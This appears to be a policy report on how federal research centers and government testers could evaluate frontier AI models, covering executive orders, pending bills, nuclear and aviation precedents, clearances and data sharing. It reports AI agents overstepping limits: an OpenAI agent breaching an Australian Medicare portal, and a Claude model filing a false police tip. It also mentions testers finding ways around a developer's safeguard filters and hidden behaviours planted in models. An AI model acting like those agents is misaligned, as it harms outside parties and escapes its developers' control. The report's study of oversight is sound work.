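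Civilian agencies face more regular decisions when they buy AI systems. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 how to manage "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment, signed by the person accepting the risk. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum exempts national security systems. If a center found that a system fails under realistic conditions, an official might withhold that signature, but the finding would protect only that agency unless others learned of it.

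The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires senior review before certain autonomous weapons enter formal development and again before they are fielded. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they rely on evidence from testing. The administration's National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, signed three days after the June order, calls on national security agencies to adopt frontier models widely and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes. A test team can measure those properties, but someone still has to decide how controllable a system must be.

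Technical evidence does not settle all of these choices. Since February the Pentagon has been in a legal fight with Anthropic and has tried to designate the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress describes this as punishment for the way Anthropic negotiated a contract. Better measurements of the company's models would probably not have resolved that dispute.

### Commitments the companies control

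On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The accord had no deadlines at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force later agreed on some with the companies. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

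These dates are near and definite, but no federal official has to decide anything on them. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no deadline for the audit. A center could influence what the companies measure by publishing a good audit method before they settle their standards. The government might become the customer later. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

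### Three bills and the defense acts

Three major proposals before Congress would replace some of this with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

The FRONTIER Act began as H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with Representative Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that this version required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size. An earlier draft from Trahan and Obernolte gave the assessments to private verification organizations, which Trahan's office argued would be more agile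 than a federal regulator (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan's later revision of the act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

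These proposals rely on regulators, auditors and government evaluators, and assign none of those roles specifically to FFRDCs. But a new regulator would have few experts at first and could hire a center to run its evaluations. The MONITOR Act would probably give such work the most influence, because an official would have to approve or refuse each release. Passage is uncertain, however. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, has to start over.

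Defense authorization acts are a more dependable route, since Congress passes one every year and often uses it to order a study from an FFRDC. The act for fiscal year 2026 created two Pentagon groups to work on AI. A steering committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is to study how advanced AI might develop and how the department should adopt and control it. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. The other group has until June 2027 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Either group could ask a defense center for help under existing agreements, and a later act could require a study from one.

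### How nuclear regulators came to use risk estimates

Nuclear safety has a long record of what happens when analysts give a regulator numerical estimates of risk. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities. Its first large use was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study. His team examined the Surry plant in Virginia and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

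The summary for the public went further, saying that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in a single event. Critics attacked the comparison and the calculations behind it. A study group of the American Physical Society concluded in 1975 that the draft had underestimated deaths from cancer in the years after an accident. In 1978 a review group appointed by the commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also found the report hard to follow and its summary misleading, but it thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more.

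In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had not predicted that accident in detail, but its ranking of dangers proved more useful than its overall estimate. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on.

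The commission used the method much more after that. A 1988 rule, for example, required plants to be able to withstand a temporary loss of all alternating-current power, a danger that risk studies had shown to be important. The reactor study therefore affected regulation, but only after years of dispute and a serious accident.

Sandia National Laboratories led much of the analysis for the successor study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. After reviewers criticized how the first draft treated uncertainty, the analysts used a more formal procedure to collect expert judgments and showed ranges instead of relying on single figures. The commission published the final version in 1990. The results helped the commission compare plants with its safety goals and supported its 1995 policy of using risk assessment more widely.

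In 1998 the commission issued a guide on how to use the estimates in some licensing decisions. A plant owner who wanted to change the terms of a license could calculate how much the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The commission would generally consider the change if the increase was below one in a million, but normally would not if it was above one in 100,000. Staff also had to consider safety margins and backup protections, but an analyst still knew before starting which results would make approval harder.

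The commission took a different approach to nuclear waste. The Energy Department wanted to build a repository and needed the commission's permission. Many of the best experts worked for the department's laboratories, so the commission could not easily use them to check the department's application. In 1987 the commission set up its own FFRDC, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas. The center helped the commission develop its 2001 licensing rule for the proposed site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and built models to test the department's claims.

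The law required the Energy Department to apply for a license and gave the commission three years to decide, with a possible fourth. The commission's staff used the center's work in a formal safety evaluation, which they completed in January 2015. They found that the design met most of the requirements but that the department still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. By then Congress had cut off the money and the licensing hearing had stalled. The case ended without a ruling, even though the center's client, the commission, had a duty to decide.

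An analyst has far less to rely on under Executive Order 14409. The NSA director can ignore an outside assessment, and the order does not require an explanation. A statute's main advantage would be that its procedures could require officials to respond to an analyst, though not to agree. The drawback is speed, since a licensing case can take years and AI developers release new models every few months.

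### A test to apply before starting

An analyst should be able to name who will make the decision, by when, and a finding that would change it. For the NSA's designation, the agency's director decides, and the developer's planned release sets the date. The designation could change if, for example, standard tests put a model just below the threshold but a center finds that the model scores well above it when given better software tools.

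The Pentagon steering committee probably passes the test too. Its leaders have a report due on January 31, 2027, and evidence that operators cannot reliably interrupt a proposed system could change what they recommend. Export controls have a responsible department but no predictable decision date, so a center would do best to keep its estimates current. No federal decision-maker is attached to the companies' December deadline. A general estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century fails the test altogether, because none of these officials would have to act differently if they learned it was 10% rather than 5%.

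## Choosing an existing center or building a new one

Once an agency has found an open decision, it can hire an existing defense center to do the analysis, go to one of the Energy Department's laboratories, set up a new center, or expand the government's own testing staff. The defense centers can start quickly and have many employees with security clearances, but they all depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the agency that designates covered frontier models. A new center could work only on AI, but it would probably take more than a year to open.

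| Route | Time to start | Pay | Depth in AI | Clearances | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing defense center | Weeks to months | Contractor salaries | Strong on cyber and military testing | Many | A defense sponsor |
| Energy laboratory | Weeks to months, with Energy's consent | Contractor salaries | Strong on computing and nuclear questions | Many at the weapons laboratories | Energy Department |
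| New Commerce center | 12 to 18 months | Contractor salaries | All still to hire | All still to obtain | Commerce Department |
| CAISSI | Already testing | Civil service limits | Small staff, agreements with five developers | Not public | Commerce, and in practice the White House |

### What the defense centers already do

In March 2024 MITRE opened a laboratory in McLean, Virginia, to help agencies assess systems that use AI. Its engineers run the systems in simulated environments, study how people work with them, and conduct red-team tests, in which they try to make a system fail or do harm. According to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, their procedure requires more assurance where a failure would do more damage, so air traffic control needs far more than a film recommendation.

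Shortly before the laboratory opened, MITRE applied this procedure in a project with a clear route to a decision. The Federal Aviation Administration and its industry partners were considering changes to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which did not cover machine learning. They went to MITRE to discuss how the standard would have to change before anyone could call a particular use of AI safe.

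MITRE also works for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It operates NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, Commerce's only FFRDC. In December 2025 NIST chose MITRE to run two new AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for critical infrastructure. NIST has since brought both into the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up research (NIST, 2026). MITRE does a broader range of AI work than any other operator of a defense center, but it lost contracts and staff in the 2025 federal cuts.

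The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities since 1988, and in 2023 it added a team for AI security incidents. Lincoln Laboratory has a supercomputer for AI research with more than 600 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models. Leading developers have hundreds of thousands of these chips, but testing a trained model takes far less computing power than training one.

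In 2020, APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, ran a contest for the Pentagon's research agency in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program then won all five of its fights against an Air Force pilot. APL is a UARC, so Congress's limits on defense FFRDCs do not apply to it.

Most of this experience concerns AI built into an aircraft, a weapon or a computer network. Testing a frontier model before release is a different job, because the model has no single use and testers may not know which software tools will bring out its full ability. A center could learn to do this testing, but a sponsor should ask which employees have done it before.

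### The spending cap and the ban on new centers

Congress limits what the Defense Department may spend on technical staff at its centers. Officials usually describe the limit as a number of staff-years, but the appropriations act for fiscal year 2026 set it in dollars, at $2,886.3 million for all the centers, of which up to $461.3 million could go to the study and analysis centers. The department divides the total among its centers.

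AI work therefore competes with everything else a center does, and a sponsor that wants a study of AI may have to give up a study of something else. According to Gallo, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office in 2018 that demand for the centers was much greater than the limit allowed and that they had to put off some work until later years.

The cap excludes two kinds of funding. It covers only money from the defense appropriations act, so a civilian agency can pay a defense center from the agency's own budget without the work counting toward the cap. It also exempts staff-years that the national and military intelligence programs pay for. The NSA gets much of its money from the national program, so it could probably pay a center to assess models without that work counting either. A center that has matched its staff to the cap might still have to hire before taking on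 the extra work.

Civilian agencies need the sponsor's permission to use a defense center, and they seldom provide much of its funding. In fiscal year 2024, the Defense Department accounted for about 96% of the research money that agencies committed to defense FFRDCs, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and experimental development*. Commerce committed nothing, so it would be a new customer.

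The rule against giving a center work that the private sector offers is also becoming harder to satisfy in AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. CAISSI's partner was Scale AI, a private company that also sells training data to AI developers. An agency could not argue that only a center can write a benchmark, but it could argue that a center has fewer conflicts of interest than such a company, or that the work requires secret data.

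Every annual defense appropriations act since 1993 has also banned new Defense Department FFRDCs. The 2026 act forbids using its money to set up a new center as an independent organization, as a separate center under an organization that already runs one, or as a consortium of existing centers and other nonprofits. For example, RAND, which already runs three defense centers, could not open a fourth to work on AI.

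An existing center can instead create an AI division if the work fits the center's stated purpose. The department's under secretary for research and engineering can approve a new UARC after a review of the need and a competition among universities. Neither the ban nor the cap stops Commerce or another civilian department from founding an FFRDC with its own money.

Both restrictions will probably continue. JED's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026), an article in a defense trade journal, reported in July that most experts expected Congress to pass a stopgap funding bill lasting until after the November elections. Stopgap bills normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

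### Energy Department laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories do much more work for other agencies. Sandia spent $4.61 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2025, of which $1.29 billion (28%) came from the Defense Department, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Livermore received $388 million of its $2.14 billion from the Defense Department. An agency that wanted one of these laboratories to study an AI model would be using an established arrangement.

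They are the obvious choice for questions about nuclear weapons. A tester has to know which answers from a model would help someone build a bomb, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test what the company's models reveal about nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, the Homeland Security Department already has a biodefense FFRDC in Maryland. However, Executive Order 14409 bases its designation only on cyber capability, so an agency would need to find another decision in which to use nuclear or biological findings.

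The Energy Department's rules can slow work at its laboratories. At those under its Office of Science, such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, the department requires an in-depth review before it approves outside work above a 20% threshold tied to the operating budget. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are in a different part of the department. In 2013 three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that hundreds of department employees at local offices were double-checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. The department had reasons to watch closely, since mishandled classified data and a laser accident had shut down Los Alamos for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million.

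### The National AI Laboratory proposal

The most detailed plan for a new center is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The federation, a science policy nonprofit, wants Commerce to sponsor an FFRDC that would study how to measure AI models and predict their behavior. Its staff would look for security weaknesses, including prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and hidden behaviors planted in it. They would also help write technical standards and advise on which models or chips need export controls.

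Pay is one of the federation's main arguments for an FFRDC, which is exempt from the civil service pay limits. The federation estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The cap was $195,200 in 2025, so those salaries would be about $390,000 and at least $976,000. The federation also expects some researchers to accept lower pay than in industry in return for the freedom to publish and choose important problems, as those who leave companies for universities already do.

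The plan comes in two sizes. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation offers the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison, with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million:

$130 million ÷ 700 = about $186,000 per person

That sum has to cover computers, offices and administration as well as salaries, yet it is less than half of what a new PhD can earn at an AI company. A laboratory with this budget could match industry pay only if it hired far fewer than 700 people. It could also pay ordinary research salaries and rely on its mission to attract staff, but it would then lose much of its advantage over the civil service.

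To create the center, Commerce would first have to prove that no existing source could meet the need as effectively. The federation argues that the likely alternatives could not, because the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI to advance science, and research in companies and universities covers only part of what Commerce needs. This is a reasonable case for a laboratory that would evaluate all kinds of models.

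The case for a new laboratory is weaker for cyber capability alone. Commerce already has a cybersecurity FFRDC, and the federation accepts that the two would need clearly separate roles. Commerce could ask the existing center to start testing models now, at least on the cyber questions that matter under the executive order. But that center may not have room for much more work, since $83.6 million of the $106.9 million in research commitments it received in fiscal year 2024 came from the Defense Department.

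Commerce would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation expects CAISI to provide this expertise, but CAISI is a small office, and its limits are one reason for building the laboratory. Congress would have to provide steady funding, and Commerce would have to find an operator without conflicts of interest. The federation suggests universities and nonprofits, including groups that specialize in measuring AI.

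Commerce's sponsorship would also create a conflict of interest, because the laboratory would look for dangers in American AI models while helping the department promote their export. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because of that conflict. Commerce's laboratory would advise rather than regulate, but its staff would still know that a bad result could hurt a product their sponsor was promoting abroad.

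### What a 17-month delay would mean

An agency sponsoring a new center must publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement policy office reviews the plan. The agency then has to choose an operator. The federation estimates 12 to 18 months from the first notice to full operation. In its clearest example, Commerce's cybersecurity center, the first notice appeared on April 22, 2013, and MITRE won the contract 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. That example may understate the delay because it leaves out the hiring that followed the award.

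AI models could change a great deal in that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for 17 months:

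17 ÷ 3.6 = 4.7 doublings

2^4.7 = about 26

The horizon would grow about 26-fold, compared with about tenfold over 12 months and 32-fold over 18 months. The best public models in November 2026 could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder set. A 26-fold increase would bring that to about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person.

The trend may not last that long, and a model's danger does not grow in proportion to its time horizon. But tests designed at the time of the first notice would probably be too easy by the time the center opened. The sponsoring agreement should therefore name the questions the center must be able to answer and let its staff choose the tests.

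The delay is a good reason not to rely on a new center for decisions in 2027, but one could still be worth building because officials will need to understand new models in 2028 and 2029. Commerce could hire an existing center for the first assessments and begin the notices for a new one at the same time. The federation says the prototype would show results sooner, but a prototype that was legally a new FFRDC would need the same notices and approvals. Commerce might avoid those steps by starting the work inside its cybersecurity center.

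### Expanding the government's own testers

CAISSI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, avoids the start-up delay because it already tests frontier models under agreements with developers. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST announced a separate testing program in July, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on data available only through the program. This restriction would make it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions.

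CAISSI has had little money. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISSI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. By comparison, the Software Engineering Institute spent $147 million of federal research money in 2024. CAISSI also has to follow federal hiring and pay rules, though Congress could loosen them for CAISSI, much as it has for some other technical agencies.

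The center's leadership has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. It adds that the commerce secretary had, about six months earlier, invited those two advisers to help manage the center.

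By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to the White House gives the testers quick access to people who can act on a warning. It also makes an unwelcome finding easier to suppress, and outsiders cannot check unpublished research.

A law could make the center more secure. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like the other pending AI bills, the bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

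Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, shows what a government's own testers can do with enough money and flexibility in hiring. It began as a task force, announced in April 2023 with £100 million, several times what Congress set aside for CAISSI's expansion. The institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, well above normal British civil service pay. It published its first results on leading models in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. Building a testing team inside government was therefore only a little faster than the fastest opening of an FFRDC in the United States.

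The institute was still publishing tests of new American models in December 2026. It answers to a minister and depends on developers' cooperation, so it isn't especially independent formally. But other researchers can at least check its published work for mistakes. The United States might also use British results directly, if the unpublished White House framework lets companies share their models with foreign governments.

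### Defense centers as outside assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that the existing defense centers check the government's assessments. Liu objects that the NSA helps set the standard for covered frontier models and also decides which models meet it, while nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch errors.

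Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. They would act as intermediaries between developers and agencies, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, where outside assessors examine the security of cloud services before federal agencies authorize them. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

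Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). They have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Under FedRAMP, by contrast, the cloud company usually pays its assessor.

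But the centers do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department would choose the assessors, fund most of their budgets and decide whether to renew their agreements. The assessors would have no financial reason to please OpenAI or Anthropic, but they might have one to avoid embarrassing a defense agency.

The conflict is clearest at IDA's center. IDA lists the NSA as the center's sponsor and, in *Center for Communications and Computing*, describes the center's job as fundamental research supporting the NSA's cybersecurity and signals intelligence missions. The center may well have the best mathematicians for the task, but it would be reviewing the judgment of the agency that decides whether the center continues to exist.

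Liu's defenders could reply that the assessors' main job is to catch technical mistakes, and that a second team can do this even if the same department pays it. Suppose the NSA's testers miss a capability because they used poor software tools, and Lincoln Laboratory finds it with better ones. The NSA would then have a specific result to reproduce or explain. An assessor with no ties to the government might be more independent, but it probably could not see the classified benchmark.

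This is a good answer for Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which the under secretary for research and engineering sponsors. It is much less convincing for IDA's center, because the NSA sponsors it. That center could help build the benchmark but should not serve as the outside check on it.

Another option is the systems engineering FFRDC that MITRE operates for the Homeland Security Department. That department also contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps lead work on the benchmark. The center spent $250 million of federal research money in 2024, and it doesn't need the Pentagon's permission or any of the Pentagon's staff-year allowance. It would not be fully separate from the Pentagon, since MITRE's largest center works for the Defense Department. But the officials who approve its work and renew its agreement would be outside the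 Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Similarly, the nuclear regulators' own center was outside the Energy Department when it checked the plans for Yucca Mountain.

Any of these assessors would add time and cost, as Liu acknowledges. The government has a model for at most 30 days, so the agencies would need to choose the assessor, agree on payment and share the benchmark before the model arrived.

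## Getting access to secrets and to companies' models

The outside assessors that Liu proposes would need access to both classified government information and AI companies' commercial secrets. The classified information includes intelligence on foreign hackers, nuclear weapon designs, and the benchmark for covered frontier models. The companies' secrets include versions of their models without safeguards, details of how they trained their models, and incident logs. A security clearance does not give an analyst the right to see these company secrets.

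Some questions require access to both secrets and a company's model. A weapons expert with secret knowledge still has to question a version of the model that will not refuse, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly.

### How clearances work

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much harm officials expect from its disclosure. To apply for a clearance, people need sponsorship from an employer with classified work, and with few exceptions they must be US citizens. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and a government official decides whether the risk of granting access is acceptable. In late 2024, top secret clearances for contractors' employees took about eight months, so a center that had only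 30 days with a model would have to use people who already had clearances.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but the official in charge of a particular secret must also agree that the person needs it for the job. An engineer at Lincoln Laboratory with a top secret clearance, for example, would still need the government's agreement to see the benchmark for frontier models. Access to information about intelligence sources and some weapons programs requires further approval. The Energy Department has its own clearances, called Q and L, for nuclear weapons information.

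The organization needs a clearance too. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, the government checks whether foreigners own or influence it, and its senior managers must get clearances. It also needs approved storage and computers if it wants to keep classified material on its premises. The defense centers did all this long ago, but a young nonprofit that tests AI models would have to go through the whole process, and foreign donors or board members could complicate its application.

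The questions used to test an AI model can be as secret as its answers. An expert who asks a model to fix a flaw in a weapon design reveals the design to anyone who can read the prompt. Either the developer must install the model on a classified computer system, or the testers must stick to questions they could ask in public.

### Data from suppliers and from AI companies

MITRE's *FFRDCs*, an introduction to the centers, explains that FFRDCs see suppliers' secrets when they help agencies plan purchases, evaluate bids and judge contractors' performance. There is a general ban on using such information to compete, and the Defense Department adds a safeguard by allowing only nonprofits to run its centers.

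The acquisition rules have long required an adviser who sees another company's proprietary data to enter a nondisclosure agreement with that company, promising to protect the data and use it only for the job. Under the Pentagon's standard agreement for restricted technical data, the company that owns the data can also take the recipient to court directly, so it does not have to rely on the government to defend its secrets.

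Several AI developers now sell to federal agencies. But an agency that buys the use of a model does not normally receive the model's training records or incident logs, so it cannot pass them on to a center. The agency would need to ask for them in the contract. Without a contract, the center gets only what the developer chooses to share.

Some developers have shared a good deal voluntarily. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given CAISSI (then CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute early versions of its safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and the scores its filters gave to each request. The testers found several ways around the filters, including one that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system in response. Outsiders using the public product would probably have found some of these weaknesses, but more slowly, because they could see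 only whether a request succeeded, not how close it came.

### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

The Energy Department's work with Anthropic began in a top secret computing environment, where experts from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) questioned a Claude model to see whether it would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The NNSA and the department's laboratories then helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic published the results in August 2025.

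Each side had information it could not give to the other. The NNSA could not hand over weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' private conversations. They worked around this in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
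2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA's experts checked whether the prompts had the right labels.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. It missed about one harmful prompt in 20, and a determined user could try more than once.

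The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample was small. Suppose the test had 100 harmless prompts. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still get through all of them without a mistake about one time in 20:

0.97^100 = about 0.05

At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 30,000 false alarms. In a run on some of Anthropic's real traffic, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about Middle East news, which a second check cleared. It also caught some Anthropic staff who were testing the model with harmful requests and did not know the classifier was running.

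Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubted the value of the underlying tests. She argued that if a model had never learned sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would not show that the testers had asked the right questions. Her objection is fair, but the reason a model lacks the knowledge matters less if the question is only whether that model could help a bomb maker. The next model may have the knowledge, so the NNSA would have to repeat the tests.

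The method should work well for other subjects. A laboratory with secret knowledge of biological weapons could write a similar list without revealing that knowledge. Outsiders would still be unable to judge the list and would have to take the government's word that the labels were right.

### How airlines pool their safety data

Aviation has a much older arrangement for sharing company secrets. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

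The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA knew aviation and had no power to punish anyone.

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started a larger program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), and MITRE's aviation FFRDC holds the data. More than 40 airlines, which fly nearly all American airline traffic, contribute flight recorder readings, such as speed and altitude, and pilots' written reports. MITRE combines these with radar tracks and weather records.

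MITRE's analysts study the data without the crews' names. A board of government and industry representatives decides what they may study, and the FAA receives combined results rather than each airline's file. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the average for the other airlines, but it cannot look up a particular competitor's rate.

The FAA has agreed not to use flight recorder data from approved airline programs to penalize airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate violations. Pilots' reports get similar protection if they arrive promptly, usually within 24 hours, and do not involve drugs, alcohol or intentional disregard for safety. Federal rules also let the FAA withhold this information from people who request government records.

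One early study examined warnings that aircraft were too close to the ground. The warnings clustered over the hills around San Francisco Bay, where normal routes took aircraft low enough over the terrain to set off the alarm. The FAA changed some of the routes and altitudes. A single airline would have seen only a few of these warnings and might have blamed faulty equipment.

But collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found in existing records that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 cases they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had enough information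 to see the danger but had left the helicopter route open.

### Whether AI companies could do the same

AI companies also learn of failures months before their competitors and the public do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

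A confidential pool could have helped other developers. In both cases, a model acted on a real website in a way its developer had not intended. A company that heard about the first case in June could have checked its own logs and tightened its agents' access before July.

MITRE already has a program for sharing anonymous reports of attacks on AI systems, which it launched with a group of companies in October 2024. The program deals mainly with security, so MITRE would have to extend it to cases in which a model did something harmful that no attacker had asked for.

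The aviation arrangement would need several changes to work for AI. Removing a company's name would do much less to hide its identity, because there are only about five leading developers, compared with 40 airlines, and engineers at rival companies could often recognize a model from its behavior. Developers also log different information in different forms, while flight recorders measure much the same things on every aircraft. AI logs can contain customers' private documents, which developers would have to remove before sharing the logs. Congress would probably need to protect the reports from disclosure, since the FAA's protection covers only aviation.

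More importantly, reporting to a pool cannot replace telling the victim. Australia needed to know in June that someone had entered its portal, whatever had caused the breach. A workable rule would require the developer to notify the affected organization within days and send the technical details to the pool separately. The promise not to punish could cover mistakes a company reported promptly, but not those it hid. Without that exception, companies could use the pool to avoid the consequences of delays like those that angered Australia and Philadelphia.

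### A cryptographic finding that nobody can publish

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, did not share the flaws.

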